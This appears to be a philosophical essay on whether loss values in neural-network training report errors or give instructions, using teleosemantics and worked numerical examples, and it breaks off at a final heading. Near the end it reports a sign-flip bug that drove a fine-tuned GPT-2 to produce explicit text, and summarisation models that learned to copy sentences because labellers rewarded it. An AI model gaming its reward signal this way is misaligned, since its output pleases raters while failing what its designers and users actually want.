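Some training procedures do use the loss value directly. The simplest is finite differences, which estimates the gradient by changing a parameter slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. In the running example, raising w to 1.01 lowers the loss to 7.9202, so the estimated slope is (7.9202 − 8) ÷ 0.01 = −7.98, close to the true −8. Changing w in both directions gives a more accurate estimate. At w = 0.99 the loss is 8.0802, so the estimated slope is (7.9202 − 8.0802) ÷ 0.02 = −8.

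Finite differences estimate the slope from the difference between two loss values, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the estimate in exact arithmetic. On a computer, adding 100 million could. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the losses at w = 1 and w = 1.01 would both round to 100,000,008 and the estimated slope would be zero. Back-propagation would still give −8, because it doesn't use the loss value.

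The main drawback of finite differences is that they need at least one extra loss calculation for every weight. Baydin and colleagues ran a test on a function from physics with 50 variables. Finite differences took about 29 times as long as calculating the function once, and the method behind back-propagation took about twice as long as calculating it once.

So-called zeroth-order methods avoid this cost by changing all the weights at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) applied the idea to language models in a method called MeZO. The program draws a random number for each weight. It calculates the loss after adding a small multiple of these numbers to the weights, and again after subtracting it. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along that random direction, and the program moves the weights along the direction in proportion to the slope.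 *GRZO* (2026) writes the update as

−α(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)ξ ÷ 2μ

where α is the step size, ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the two losses, ξ is the list of random numbers and μ is the small multiple.

Here the losses replace the gradient used in ordinary training. Their difference determines how far the weights move and whether they move along the random direction or against it. One direction provides little information about a model with billions of weights, so the gradient estimates are noisy. *GRZO* reduces the noise by testing more directions with the same number of forward passes.

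Learning from loss differences also changes which parts of the model improve most. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) reports that most of the useful learning takes place in a single layer, where random changes have an especially strong effect on the final loss. With ordinary gradients, the improvement is spread more evenly across layers. These methods are also becoming more efficient. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, report that a training step on a 14-billion-parameter model took only 1.16 per cent longer than running the model for the same calculations.

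Evolution strategies compare a group of models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a language model in each round, added random noise to the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored well and away from the noise in copies that scored badly. On an arithmetic puzzle, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning method they tested reached 55.1 per cent.

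The scores were rewards, which measure how good an answer is without specifying the correct one. The same procedure would work with losses if low values counted as good. Before each update, the program subtracts the group's average from every score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 would therefore not change the result.

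Other evolution strategies use only the ranking of the losses. If three copies have losses of 8.08, 8.00 and 7.92, changing the last loss to 2.00 would leave the ranking, and therefore the update, the same. With the method of Qiu and colleagues, the update would change, because the middle copy would go from exactly average to worse than average.

### Choosing the step size and when to stop

Some procedures take the direction from the gradient and use loss values to decide how far to go. A full line search calculates the loss at many points along that direction and chooses the point with the lowest loss, so it needs only the ranking of the losses. In the running example, it might try w = 2, 3 and 4, find losses of 2, 0 and 2, and choose w = 3.

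A full line search takes a lot of computation for a large language model. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (McGee, Bergou and Dutta, 2026) uses just two extra loss calculations, one slightly ahead of the current weights and one slightly behind. Together with the current loss, these give an estimate of how sharply the loss curves. With the losses at w = 0.99, 1 and 1.01, the estimate is (7.9202 − 2 × 8 + 8.0802) ÷ 0.01² = 4. Dividing the size of the slope, 8, by this curvature gives a step of 2, which takes w from 1 to 3 in one update. An added constant cancels here too, because the formula adds it twice and subtracts it twice.

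But one of the variants that McGee and colleagues tested depends on the level of the loss. It approximates the curve with a ratio of two polynomials, and the current loss is part of the formula. If we allow steps of up to 4 in the running example, this variant gives a step of 4, which takes w to 5 and leaves the loss at 8. If we add 100 to the loss function, it gives a step of about 1.65, which takes w to 2.65 and lowers the original loss to 0.24. The added constant changes the update, although the task is the same. Some other rules for choosing the step size also use the level, because they compare the loss with a target.

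Engineers often reduce the step size when the loss reaches a plateau. A program records the lowest loss so far and cuts the step size if several checks pass without a sufficient improvement. If any new low counts as an improvement, the program uses only the ranking of the losses, and if the loss has to fall by a fixed amount, it uses the difference between them. If the loss has to fall by a percentage, its absolute level matters as well. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a fall from 2.00 to 1.95 counts as an improvement because it is 2.5 per cent. If 100 is added to every loss, the same fall is from 102.00 to 101.95, or about 0.05 per cent, and does not count.

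Early stopping uses the loss on held-out data, which are examples that the program does not use to update the weights. If the held-out loss at successive checks is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.62, the program stops and keeps the weights from the third check. This simple form of early stopping needs only the ranking of the losses. The rise after the third check suggests that the network has started to fit peculiarities of its training data. The training loss might not show this, because it could still be falling.

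Finally, engineers watch a graph of the loss during training. They use its level because they often know roughly what it should be. For example, a classifier that assigns equal probabilities to 1,000 categories has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A much higher loss at the start suggests a mistake in the set-up. Engineers also look at differences, such as a sudden spike, and rank training runs by loss. Depending on what else they know, they might respond to the same loss by stopping the run, changing the step size, inspecting the data or doing nothing.

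### Several signals with one name

| Procedure | What it uses | Does adding 100 to the loss change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation with the simple update rule | No loss value | No |
| Finite differences and MeZO | Difference | No, apart from rounding |
| Evolution strategies | Differences relative to the group's spread, or ranking | No, apart from rounding |
| Full line search | Ranking | No |
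| Step-size rule using a ratio of polynomials | Level and differences | Yes |
| Plateau schedule | Ranking, difference or level | Only with a percentage threshold |
| Early stopping | Ranking on held-out data | No |
| Engineers watching a graph | Level, differences and ranking | Yes, unless they know about it |

"The loss signal" therefore refers to several signals, often with different values, that different parts of training use. Early stopping uses losses on held-out data, and MeZO uses the losses at two points on either side of the current weights. In the running example, MeZO could update w using 7.9202 and 8.0802 without calculating the loss at the current w, which is 8.

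This matters for the argument that a training process has a goal because it explicitly calculates a loss. In ordinary training, the part of the process that improves the network does not use the loss value, so nothing that part does can give the value content. If the 8 has content there, the content must come from whoever or whatever else uses the value, such as the engineers or a program that adjusts the step size. The argument has a better starting point in MeZO, where differences between losses guide changes to the weights, but what those differences represent is a separate question from what the 8 represents.

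## What would a loss value report, and could the report be false?

Engineers who see a loss of 8 on a graph treat it as a report of how far the network's output is from the label. Few philosophers have asked whether they are right to do so, but some have discussed a similar signal in the brain, the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

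### Prediction errors in the brain

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that these signals represent something about another representation. The argument relies on the actor-critic model from computer science, in which one component chooses actions and another learns how good they are. In a simple version, the system stores an estimate, V, of the average reward for each action, and chooses actions in proportion to their estimates. When an action brings a reward, r, the error is

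δ = r − V

and the new estimate is V + αδ, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a monkey's brain stores an estimate of 4 drops of juice for pressing a button, and one press yields 6. The error is +2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.2. If the press had yielded 3 drops, the error would have been −1 and the estimate would have fallen to 3.9.

Recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues suggest that dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain carry such a signal. The blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), which discusses Shea's paper, describes the results. The monkeys had learned that a cue came about a second before a reward such as juice. When the reward came without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the reward followed the cue, they fired at the cue but did not respond to the reward. When the cue came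 without the reward, their firing dropped at the moment the reward was due. Neurons that simply signalled reward would have responded to the expected reward too. This interpretation is widely accepted, but The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* argues that neuroscientists should re-evaluate it in light of newer experiments.

Explaining the burst at the cue requires temporal-difference learning, a fuller version of the model that also counts rewards still to come. De Font Reaulx gives its error as δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s), where s is one situation and s′ is the next. An unexpected cue brings no juice, so r is 0, but it raises the predicted reward, so the error is positive. The formula can therefore compare one prediction with another. If the brain predicts 5 drops both before and after an uninformative event, the error is 0, even if only 2 drops are coming.

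Shea calls a signal a metarepresentation if its correctness or satisfaction condition concerns the *content* of another representation. The blog post gives the example of a price tag. Someone who says the price is lower than last week is talking about the tag's content, while someone who says a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is talking only about the representation itself.

On Shea's account, the dopamine signal has the descriptive content that the stored estimate differs from the current reward by a certain amount, and the directive content that the estimate should go up or down in proportion. This makes the signal one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

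### Is the signal really about another representation?

Shea also considers how someone might argue that this reading claims too much, and discusses work by Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on metacognitive feelings, such as feeling sure of an answer. Proust's view depends on the distinction between a content and its vehicle, the physical item that carries it, such as ink on a price tag or the firing of a neuron. In the online discussion *How does metacognition work?*, Proust holds that the brain can monitor how its vehicles behave without examining their contents. Applied to dopamine, this suggests that the brain merely subtracts one level of activity from another.

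*Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* replies to a similar objection. It accepts that the brain checks for discrepancies between vehicles, but compares this to a program that proves theorems by manipulating symbols according to their form. It would be silly to deny that truth constrains what such a program does. The comparison shows that an operation on vehicles can have content, but not that every such operation does, since kitchen scales also compare two quantities without having content.

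On Millikan's theory, the signal's content has to include the brain's estimate. Suppose the button gives 6 drops on average and the brain's estimate is still 4. A press that gives 6 drops then produces an error of +2. If the signal were about the world alone, +2 would mean "this press gave two drops more than usual", which is false here because 6 drops is the usual amount. Raising the estimate is still the right response, because the estimate was too low.

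Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Proust (2019) reserves "metarepresentation" for representations that refer to the meaning of a proposition, as when someone judges that they believe they have solved a problem. A burst of dopamine would hardly qualify. Shea's weaker definition, which does not require the animal to have a concept of belief or of an estimate, is the relevant one for a number in a computer.

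### Pain and Mann on error signals

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) is the closest published treatment of error signals in Millikan's terms. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain contains a hierarchy of models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below it, and the lowest predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the difference between what was predicted and what occurred travels up the hierarchy as an error signal.

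Pain and Mann treat the lower model as the sender and the higher one as the receiver. Both have the function of keeping prediction error low over the long term. The receiver has no direct access to the world, but adjusting in response to the signal makes it more successful. They argue that explaining this success requires a relation between the signal and the circumstances on which success depends, and that this relation is the signal's descriptive content.

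They take an error signal to describe how much the prediction differs from the input. Its directive content is that the receiver should either revise its model or change the world, so that later errors shrink. They illustrate the two responses with someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. The person's brain predicts the sensations of turning on the light, and the resulting error disappears when the person turns it on. The light reveals a pile of clothes on a chair, producing a new error, which the brain removes by dropping the hypothesis that there was a figure.

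Pain and Mann argue that Shea's reasoning carries over to predictive processing, with one change. In the actor-critic model, the error concerns a stored estimate of reward. In predictive processing, it concerns the prediction that a model sent out, not the model itself. Shea discusses a signal that neuroscientists have recorded, whereas Pain and Mann do not regard it as settled that the brain contains the hierarchies that predictive processing describes. They claim only that if it does, its error signals have these contents.

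Pain and Mann also ask how error signals could help make the models accurate in the first place, if those signals are metarepresentations and so need an existing representation to be about. They answer that how a model gets its content is separate from how it stays accurate. A model represents the world by resembling its causal structure, and a brain might start with some rough resemblance built in.

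An untrained neural network usually has random weights, so this answer doesn't apply to it directly. But engineers decide before training that one output will stand for the probability of "cat" and another for the probability of "dog". The outputs therefore already have a conventional meaning, and an early loss value can describe how wrong they are.

### From brains to training programs

Much of Pain and Mann's account applies to the loss, though they do not apply it there themselves. They hold that explicit design can give a device a proper function, as can natural selection and reinforcement learning, so code that engineers wrote can have one.

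The sender would be the code that calculates the loss. The receiver could be a schedule that cuts the step size when the loss stops falling, but not the ordinary update rule, which doesn't use the value. The schedule has no access to the pictures, labels or outputs, so it has to rely on the loss. Suppose engineers kept such schedules because cutting the step size at a plateau tended to help. It helped when the network had really stopped getting closer to the labels, so that is plausibly what the series of loss values describes.

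The engineers are another receiver. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes meaning that depends on an interpreter, as a word's meaning plausibly does, from meaning that does not. A loss value on a graph can have the first kind, because engineers know what the number measures and read it accordingly. This makes the descriptive reading easy to defend when engineers are the receiver, but it does not show that the training process represents anything by itself.

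The dopamine signal also has a direction, which the loss lacks, since firing rises when an outcome is better than expected and drops when it is worse. The residual of −4 is therefore a closer counterpart to the signal than the loss is. The brain could also carry out the actor-critic update without calculating the loss. The update is the same as gradient descent on the loss ½(r − V)², which falls at a rate of δ as V rises, so a step of size α changes V by αδ.

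Programs also usually average the loss over many examples, whereas the error in the simple actor-critic model concerns one reward and one estimate. Four examples with losses of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as four with losses of 2 each. The average describes the group and may not match the loss for any single output.

### A mislabelled picture

On the descriptive reading, a loss value could report either the distance between the output and the label or how wrong the network is about the world. These usually go together, but when a picture is mislabelled, the output can be far from the label and still be right about the picture.

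Suppose someone mislabels a photograph of a cat as "dog". The network assigns a probability of 0.9 to cat, 0.05 to dog and 0.05 to horse. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.00, which is high even though the network is right about the photograph. The report is true if the loss reports distance from the label, but false if it reports error about the photograph.

The table adds the other combinations. All four rows are about the same photograph of a cat, and the network always assigns the remaining 0.05 to horse.

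| Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Loss | Distance from the label | Error about the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Small | Small |
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.00 | Large | Large |
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.00 | Large | Small |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.11 | Small | Large |

In the last row, the network repeats the labeller's mistake and gets a low loss for it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels. One network gives a probability of 0.9 to the animal shown in every picture and 0.05 to each of the other two, so its average loss is about 0.134. Another gives 0.9 to whatever the label names, including the ten mistakes, and its average loss is about 0.105. An engineer who chooses the network with the lower loss would get the one that is confidently wrong about ten pictures.

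Pain and Mann's account does not settle whether a loss value reports a network's mismatch with its labels or its error about the world. They say that an error signal describes the difference between prediction and input, but in their example of a rat pressing a lever, they also say that the signal has a descriptive relation to the lever. They can say both because they follow the philosopher Jakob Hohwy in holding that a model comes to represent the world accurately by minimising its prediction error. When labels are wrong, however, reducing the mismatch with them can make a network less accurate about the world, so an account of loss values has to choose between the two.

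On Millikan's theory, what a loss value reports depends on its consumer. An engineer checking whether the update rule is working needs the loss to track distance from the labels, even if some labels are wrong. An engineer choosing a network to sort new photographs needs it to track errors about the animals themselves. The same loss of 0.105 can therefore be a true report for the first engineer and a misleading one for the second.

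Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, takes the vehicles in the brain to be real but gives a pragmatic account of their content. On a similar view of loss values, whether a loss value describes an error or prescribes a target would depend on what someone is trying to explain. A teleosemanticist would want to settle the question by looking at the history of the consumer, which is harder when engineers use one number for several purposes.

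### Other ways to be wrong

A report of distance from the labels can be false, though not because the labels are wrong. The clearest cause is a numerical fault. In the rounding example from Barron and colleagues, the program returned a loss of exactly 0 although the output was not quite at the label, so the report was slightly false.

A programming mistake can produce a larger error. If someone forgets to halve the squared residual in the running example, the program returns 16. That is the correct value of a different loss function, so calling it an error assumes that the program was supposed to calculate the original one. This standard can come from the engineers' intentions or from the code's proper function, if it has one. Some faults produce no report, rather than a false one. For example, a score of 100 is too large for a simple softmax calculation in 32-bit arithmetic, and the program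 may return the marker for "not a number".

A loss value can be a true report on a small batch but a false report on the whole data set. Suppose the average loss over the data set is 0.5, but a batch of four examples has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The program correctly returns the batch average, 0.2, which is 0.3 too low for the data set. An opinion poll can be wrong in the same way even if the pollsters count every answer correctly. Engineers who know this treat the 0.2 as an estimate, which need not be false if it comes with a suitable margin of error.

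The value can also be out of date. In the running example, the program calculates a loss of 8 at w = 1 and then changes w to 1.8. If the log shows "loss after update 1: 8", the entry is false, because the loss is now 2.88. The entry would be true if it were labeled "loss before update 1". Averages over time make this harder to notice. The losses before the first four updates are 8, 2.88, 1.04 and 0.37, which average about 3.07. If a program displays this average after the fourth update, the figure is more than twenty times the current loss of 0.13.

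### Can a number be false if it follows from a definition?

One might object that none of this is misrepresentation. The loss function defines the loss as half the squared residual, so an output of 2 and a label of 6 give a loss of 8 by definition, and it seems the 8 could not be wrong. A thermometer reading can be wrong because the temperature is separate from the reading, whereas the 8 is the loss itself.

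This is true of the mathematical quantity, but the number a program stores in memory may differ from that quantity. Shea's 2018 book describes the parts of Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine, as representations of numbers. If a cog slipped, the machine would show the wrong result, although the right one followed from the definition. The loss that was rounded to 0 is wrong in the same way.

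A correct calculation can still produce a false report if its inputs are wrong. If a teacher writes down 150 centimetres for a child who is 140 centimetres tall, the average of the recorded heights can be calculated correctly without being the class's true average height. Similarly, the loss for the mislabelled picture is correct for the output and the label, but it misrepresents how well the network identified what the photograph shows.

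The objection does have force against the more modest reading. If the loss reports only the distance between this output and this label, it can be false only when the program malfunctions or someone attributes the value to the wrong weights or examples. It may then be unclear why we should call the value a report rather than the result of a calculation.

One way to decide whether a loss value describes something is to ask whether its being false ever explains anything. In a reply to commentators on his 2018 book, Shea points to cases in which misrepresentation explains failure. For example, people with delusions struggle in their lives partly because they badly misrepresent the world. In other cases, such as brain lesions, properties of the representational vehicles, rather than their content, explain the behaviour.

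The engineer who chose the network with a loss of 0.105 resembles the person with a delusion. The choice went wrong because the engineer falsely believed that the lower loss meant fewer mistakes about animals. The sudden drop in accuracy that Barron and colleagues observed is more like a lesion, because rounding errors in the gradients explain it, rather than the false loss of 0.

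## Does a loss value also tell the system what to do?

The argument that a loss value also tells the system what to do rests on a comparison with the hen's food call, which leads straight to movement. A training program also goes straight from error to correction. In the running example, where w is 1, the input is 2 and the label is 6, the program computes a residual of −4 and a gradient of −8 and raises w to 1.8. It never weighs the error against a goal. On the pushmi-pullyu reading, one signal therefore both reports the mismatch and directs the program to reduce it. Pain and Mann read prediction errors in the brain the same way.

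A loss value tells the system what to do only if there is an instruction with definite content and a signal that could carry it. For Millikan, a directive needs a satisfaction condition, so it isn't enough that the program responds in some way. The candidate signals are the loss value of 8, the residual of −4 and the gradient of −8.

### Four candidate instructions

The instruction could be any of the following:

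- Change the weight by this much.
- Make this number smaller.
- Give the label next time.
- Match the world.

Only the gradient could specify how much to change the weight. A loss of 8 doesn't determine whether w should rise or fall. The residual determines a change in w only after the program multiplies it by the input.

Even the gradient determines how far w moves only in combination with an update rule. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained the networks in *Generative Adversarial Nets* with momentum, a rule that adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. If that fraction is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and then to 3. The gradient of −4.8 at w = 1.8 contributes 0.48 to the second step, and the other 0.72 is left over from the first, so the gradient alone doesn't prescribe how much to raise w. At w = 3 the gradient is zero, but momentum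 still carries w to 4.08.

If a loss value is read as an instruction, the best reading is "make this number smaller." The ordinary update rule uses the gradient of the loss and not its value, so a loss of 8 cannot direct the update. MeZO fits this reading better, because it uses differences between loss values to determine its updates, and engineers use it because those updates tend to lower the loss.

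"Give the label next time" requires a signal from which the consumer could work out the label. An output of 2 and a residual of −4 imply a label of 6, but an output of 2 and a loss of 8 fit a label of either 6 or −2. Taken strictly, the instruction also goes unfulfilled after most updates, as in the example, where the next output is 3.6. This is no objection in itself, because on Millikan's account most desires may go unfulfilled too, but here engineers cause the shortfall on purpose. A step size of 0.25 would take w to 3 and the output to 6 in one update, yet they usually prefer smaller steps because the same weights have to work for many other examples. "Move the output towards the label" is therefore a more plausible instruction.

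"Match the world" goes beyond what the update rule responds to. If someone labels a cat "dog", the residual moves the network towards "dog". A defender could reply that the eyeblink reflex keeps its function despite many useless blinks, and that engineers keep training classifiers because most labels are right. But teleosemantics, as Artiga notes, relies on the least detailed explanation of the consumer's success. An explanation of how updates reduce a mismatch has to mention the label but not the cat, which is needed only to explain why engineers keep training classifiers.

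The four instructions are hard to separate because they are usually satisfied together. Changing the weight moves the output towards the label, which lowers the loss, and the label is usually right. Philosophers call this kind of problem indeterminacy, where a signal contributes to a chain of effects and it is unclear which of them determines its content. Cases in which one effect occurs without the next can help separate the instructions.

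Adding a second training example, with an input of 1 and a label of 1, gives one such case. The model already gets this example right at w = 1. The program averages the two gradients and raises w to 1.4. The average loss falls from 4 to 2.6, but the output for the second example moves from 1 to 1.4, away from its label.

| Case | Weight changes as calculated | Loss falls | Output moves towards its label | Output becomes more accurate |
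|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size of 0.6, so w jumps from 1 to 5.8 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second example, already correct | Yes | Yes, on average | No | No |
| Cat with the label "dog" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The weight changes as calculated in every row, even the one where training makes the model worse, so changing the weight is a poor explanation of why anyone kept the procedure. Millikan, however, allows a state to have the function of helping to produce each later stage of a process. In ordinary training, the best candidate for an instruction is "move the output towards the label", and the residual is the signal best suited to convey it.

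### Is the signal only a trigger?

By the signalling-game test, a gradient is as directive as a signal can be, because the update follows from it without any inference. With the simple update rule and a step size of 0.1, a gradient of −8 always raises the weight by 0.8. For Ward, this fixed response is the problem, because a state with only one way of acting is a mere trigger. A heartbeat also moves blood without any inference, so the lack of inference doesn't show that a gradient is an instruction.

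The residual fits a prescriptive reading better than the loss value does. Suppose two training cases at w = 1 both have a residual of −4. In one, the input is 2 and the label is 6, and in the other, the input is −2 and the label is 2. The update raises w to 1.8 in the first case and lowers it to 0.2 in the second, but the output rises by 1.6 in both, from 2 to 3.6 and from −2 to −0.4. Networks with different structures would change different weights in response to the same residual, again moving the output towards the label. The residual also makes what Ward calls a specific contribution, since halving it halves the rise in the output.

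Whether this is enough depends on how finely one divides behaviour, which Ward leaves open. Raising w and lowering w look like different behaviours, but in both cases the program multiplies the residual by the input and subtracts a tenth of the result from w.

If whether the residual represents an outcome depends on researchers' purposes, then it does for someone studying why one training method works in networks of many shapes, but not for a programmer checking one line of code. If it depends on the consumer, which here is the update rule, then the residual probably does not represent an outcome, because the rule has a single formula.

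Ward's example of a grasp that adapts to a lost finger suggests a sharper test, which is whether the residual produces similar compensation. Suppose a model multiplies inputs of 2 and 1 by weights of 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. The output is 2, so with a label of 6 the residual is again −4. An ordinary update adds 0.8 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second, and the output rises to 4. If engineers freeze the first weight, the second still rises by 0.4, with no extra increase to compensate, so the output reaches only 2.4.

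The system would catch up over later updates, because the residuals would stay larger for longer. But a series of new signals would then be producing the correction, as in the Watt governor, whose arm angle Ward does not count as a directive representation.

The residual is a borderline case on Ward's standard, since it is flexible across inputs but does not compensate within an update. It plausibly counts as a pushmi-pullyu signal, one that both describes and directs, on Millikan's more permissive standard. This result is weaker than it sounds if Artiga is right that teleosemantics makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu one. The loss value has no directive content for the ordinary update rule on either standard.

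### Two networks that push one number in opposite directions

Where a procedure does use loss values, "make this number smaller" can look like part of what a loss is. But whether a program lowers or raises a number depends on the program. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, make this easy to see. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples such as pictures. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample is real, meaning that it comes from the training data. Both train on the same quantity:

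V = average of ln(probability for real samples) + average of ln(1 − probability for generated samples)

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives a real picture a 0.8 probability of being real and a generated one 0.3. Then V is ln 0.8 + ln 0.7, or about −0.58. If the discriminator improves and gives them 0.9 and 0.1, V rises to −0.21. If the generator improves and its picture gets 0.6, V falls to −1.14. The value −0.58 therefore doesn't determine whether V should go up or down, because that depends on which network is being updated.

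The networks learn from gradients and don't need the value of V, but the same gradient can also lead to opposite updates. The discriminator calculates its probability of 0.3 from a raw score, and V changes with that score at a rate of −0.3. A discriminator update uses this rate to lower the score, while a generator update uses it to change the generator so that its pictures get a higher score.

One could object that these networks have two losses. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the game this way, with a separate loss for each network. In the simplest version, the two losses always add up to zero, so here the discriminator's would be 0.58 and the generator's −0.58. Each network then lowers its own loss, so "make this number smaller" seems to hold for both.

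But the minus sign has only moved from the update rule into the number. An engineer can write the procedure with one number and two update rules, or with two numbers and one update rule, and the weights will change in the same way. If an instruction appears or disappears depending on this choice, it belongs to the number and the rule together.

The ideal end of training is also hard to describe as a low or high score. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against an ideal discriminator, the generator does best when its samples have the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator then gives every sample a probability of 0.5, and V is −ln 4, or about −1.39. This is worse for the discriminator than its starting value of −0.58, even though the generator now produces the samples the engineers wanted.

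Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in practice, engineers can instead train the generator to raise ln(probability for generated samples). When the discriminator gives a generated picture a probability of 0.01, the original objective changes with the discriminator's score at a rate of 0.01 in magnitude, compared with 0.99 for the alternative. The two networks then no longer optimize the same quantity, but they still push the score in opposite directions.

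Millikan's theory can accommodate all this because it makes content relative to a consumer. But it requires the producer and consumer to cooperate, which is an odd way to describe two networks that Goodfellow and colleagues compare to counterfeiters and police. The networks cooperate only in the sense that engineers keep the pair because their competition produces realistic samples.

### A flipped sign at OpenAI

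A programming mistake shows what happens when the direction is wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to give each continuation a reward. Training increased this reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model's language.

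A bug in reorganised code then flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model therefore learned to write negative text in natural language. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only such content, even when the opening was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

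The double flip makes sense if the first flip reversed the whole training score, including the penalty, and the second flip restored the penalty. The table uses made-up numbers, and training favours the highest score in each column.

| Continuation | Reward | Penalty | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Penalty restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Explicit | −2 | 0.1 | −2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
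| Gibberish | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

Suppose the reward model correctly gave an explicit continuation −2, and the bug turned this into +2. This can be described in two ways, and the weights change in the same way on both. If the signal is the +2, it was a false report, and the update rule worked as usual by making high-scoring text more likely. If the signal is the −2 and the reversal is part of the consumer, the report was true and the consumer malfunctioned.

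We can use teleosemantics to choose between them by looking at history. Update rules of this kind were useful because high numbers marked text that people preferred, and the bug changed the number but not the rule. So the number was false, but its directive content, something like "make text like this more likely", was satisfied. The same happens when a hen calls by mistake and the chicks run to her and find no food.

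If someone had instead put a plus sign where the update rule needs a minus, the error would be in the consumer. In the running example, w would then go from 1 to 0.2 and the loss from 8 to 15.68. Both loss values would be true, and an engineer watching the graph would see that something was wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues define the reward model's loss as the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the option people chose, and print the formula without a minus sign. The result is about −0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and −0.11 when it is 0.9, so better models get higher values. Minimising the formula as printed would train the reward model to disagree with people. Readers also have to infer the intended direction from the word "loss" and the purpose of the project, because they can't tell it from the value alone.

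### Who would be instructing whom?

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the incident by letting any labeller stop the training. Pulling such a cord is a clear instruction. A particular person gives it, the people running the process receive it, and it is satisfied when the process stops. With a loss value, it is much harder to identify who would be giving the instruction and who would be receiving it.

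In ordinary training the network never receives the loss as an input, although people casually say that the loss tells a model it was wrong. In the running example, the network receives a 2 and returns a 2, and then another part of the program changes its weight. *Dreams of AI alignment* similarly objects that the phrase "AIs are incentivized to" reverses cause and effect, because the reward optimises the AI, and the AI probably won't optimise the reward. Engineers could use a different set-up in which the network receives earlier losses as part of its input.

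The update rule receives an error signal in the form of the gradient. It has no other aims and cannot disregard the gradient, but Millikan's theory doesn't require that a recipient be able to refuse, so the update rule qualifies as a recipient. The system that the signal instructs is then the update rule, which consists of a few lines of arithmetic.

Engineers receive the loss value itself and combine it with other facts and their own aims, so for them it is mainly a description. They can also turn it into an order by agreeing on a response in advance. If a team decides to stop any run whose loss exceeds 10, a loss of 11 works as an order to whoever is on duty, which it would not do without the rule. This order meets Ward's condition because the person could stop the run from a laptop or by phoning the data centre, and the outcome would be the same.

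For Millikan, the sender need only be a producer, such as the code that calculates the residual. If an instruction must come from a person, several people are often involved. At OpenAI, the researchers told labellers to "Choose the most positive and happy continuation", and code turned the labellers' choices into rewards. The written instruction is plainly directive, but Ziegler and colleagues add that labellers also learned from about 50 example comparisons, so it did not fully define the task. None of these people wanted explicit text, so if the flipped reward was an order, it did not express their wishes.

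### Functions from design and from selection

A signal can have a function that nobody intends on a given occasion. Millikan's example is lying, where the speaker's purpose conflicts with the function the sentence form has from its history. In machine learning, design and selection can each give something a function, and the two functions can differ.

Design and selection mostly give the same function to the code that calculates a loss. Engineers write the code to measure error, and they copy it from project to project because training with it works. But selection within a training run acts on the weights. Training retains weight changes that tend to lower the loss, while each loss value is new and usually isn't used again after the program logs it. Training can therefore give functions to parts of a network, such as the word embeddings that Mallory analyses, without giving any to the loss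 value.

Ziegler and colleagues' work on summaries shows that training can select for behaviour far from what the designers intended. They wanted useful summaries and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy, but gave no such instruction about copying. Their main models copied whole sentences from the original 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labellers in a hurry may have used it as a quick check for accuracy. They preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles.

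If the directive content of the rewards came from the researchers' design, it was something like "summarise well", and the models fell short of it. If it came from what training selected for, it was closer to "write what labellers will choose", and the models did that. The design-based description is more useful for deciding what to fix, and the selection-based one for predicting what a model will do. A teleosemanticist who wants the reward to have one objective content has to choose between them. The theory usually appeals to history to determine content, but that doesn't decide the question here because the rewards have both a history of design and a history of selection.

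### Should anyone say that a loss represents a goal?

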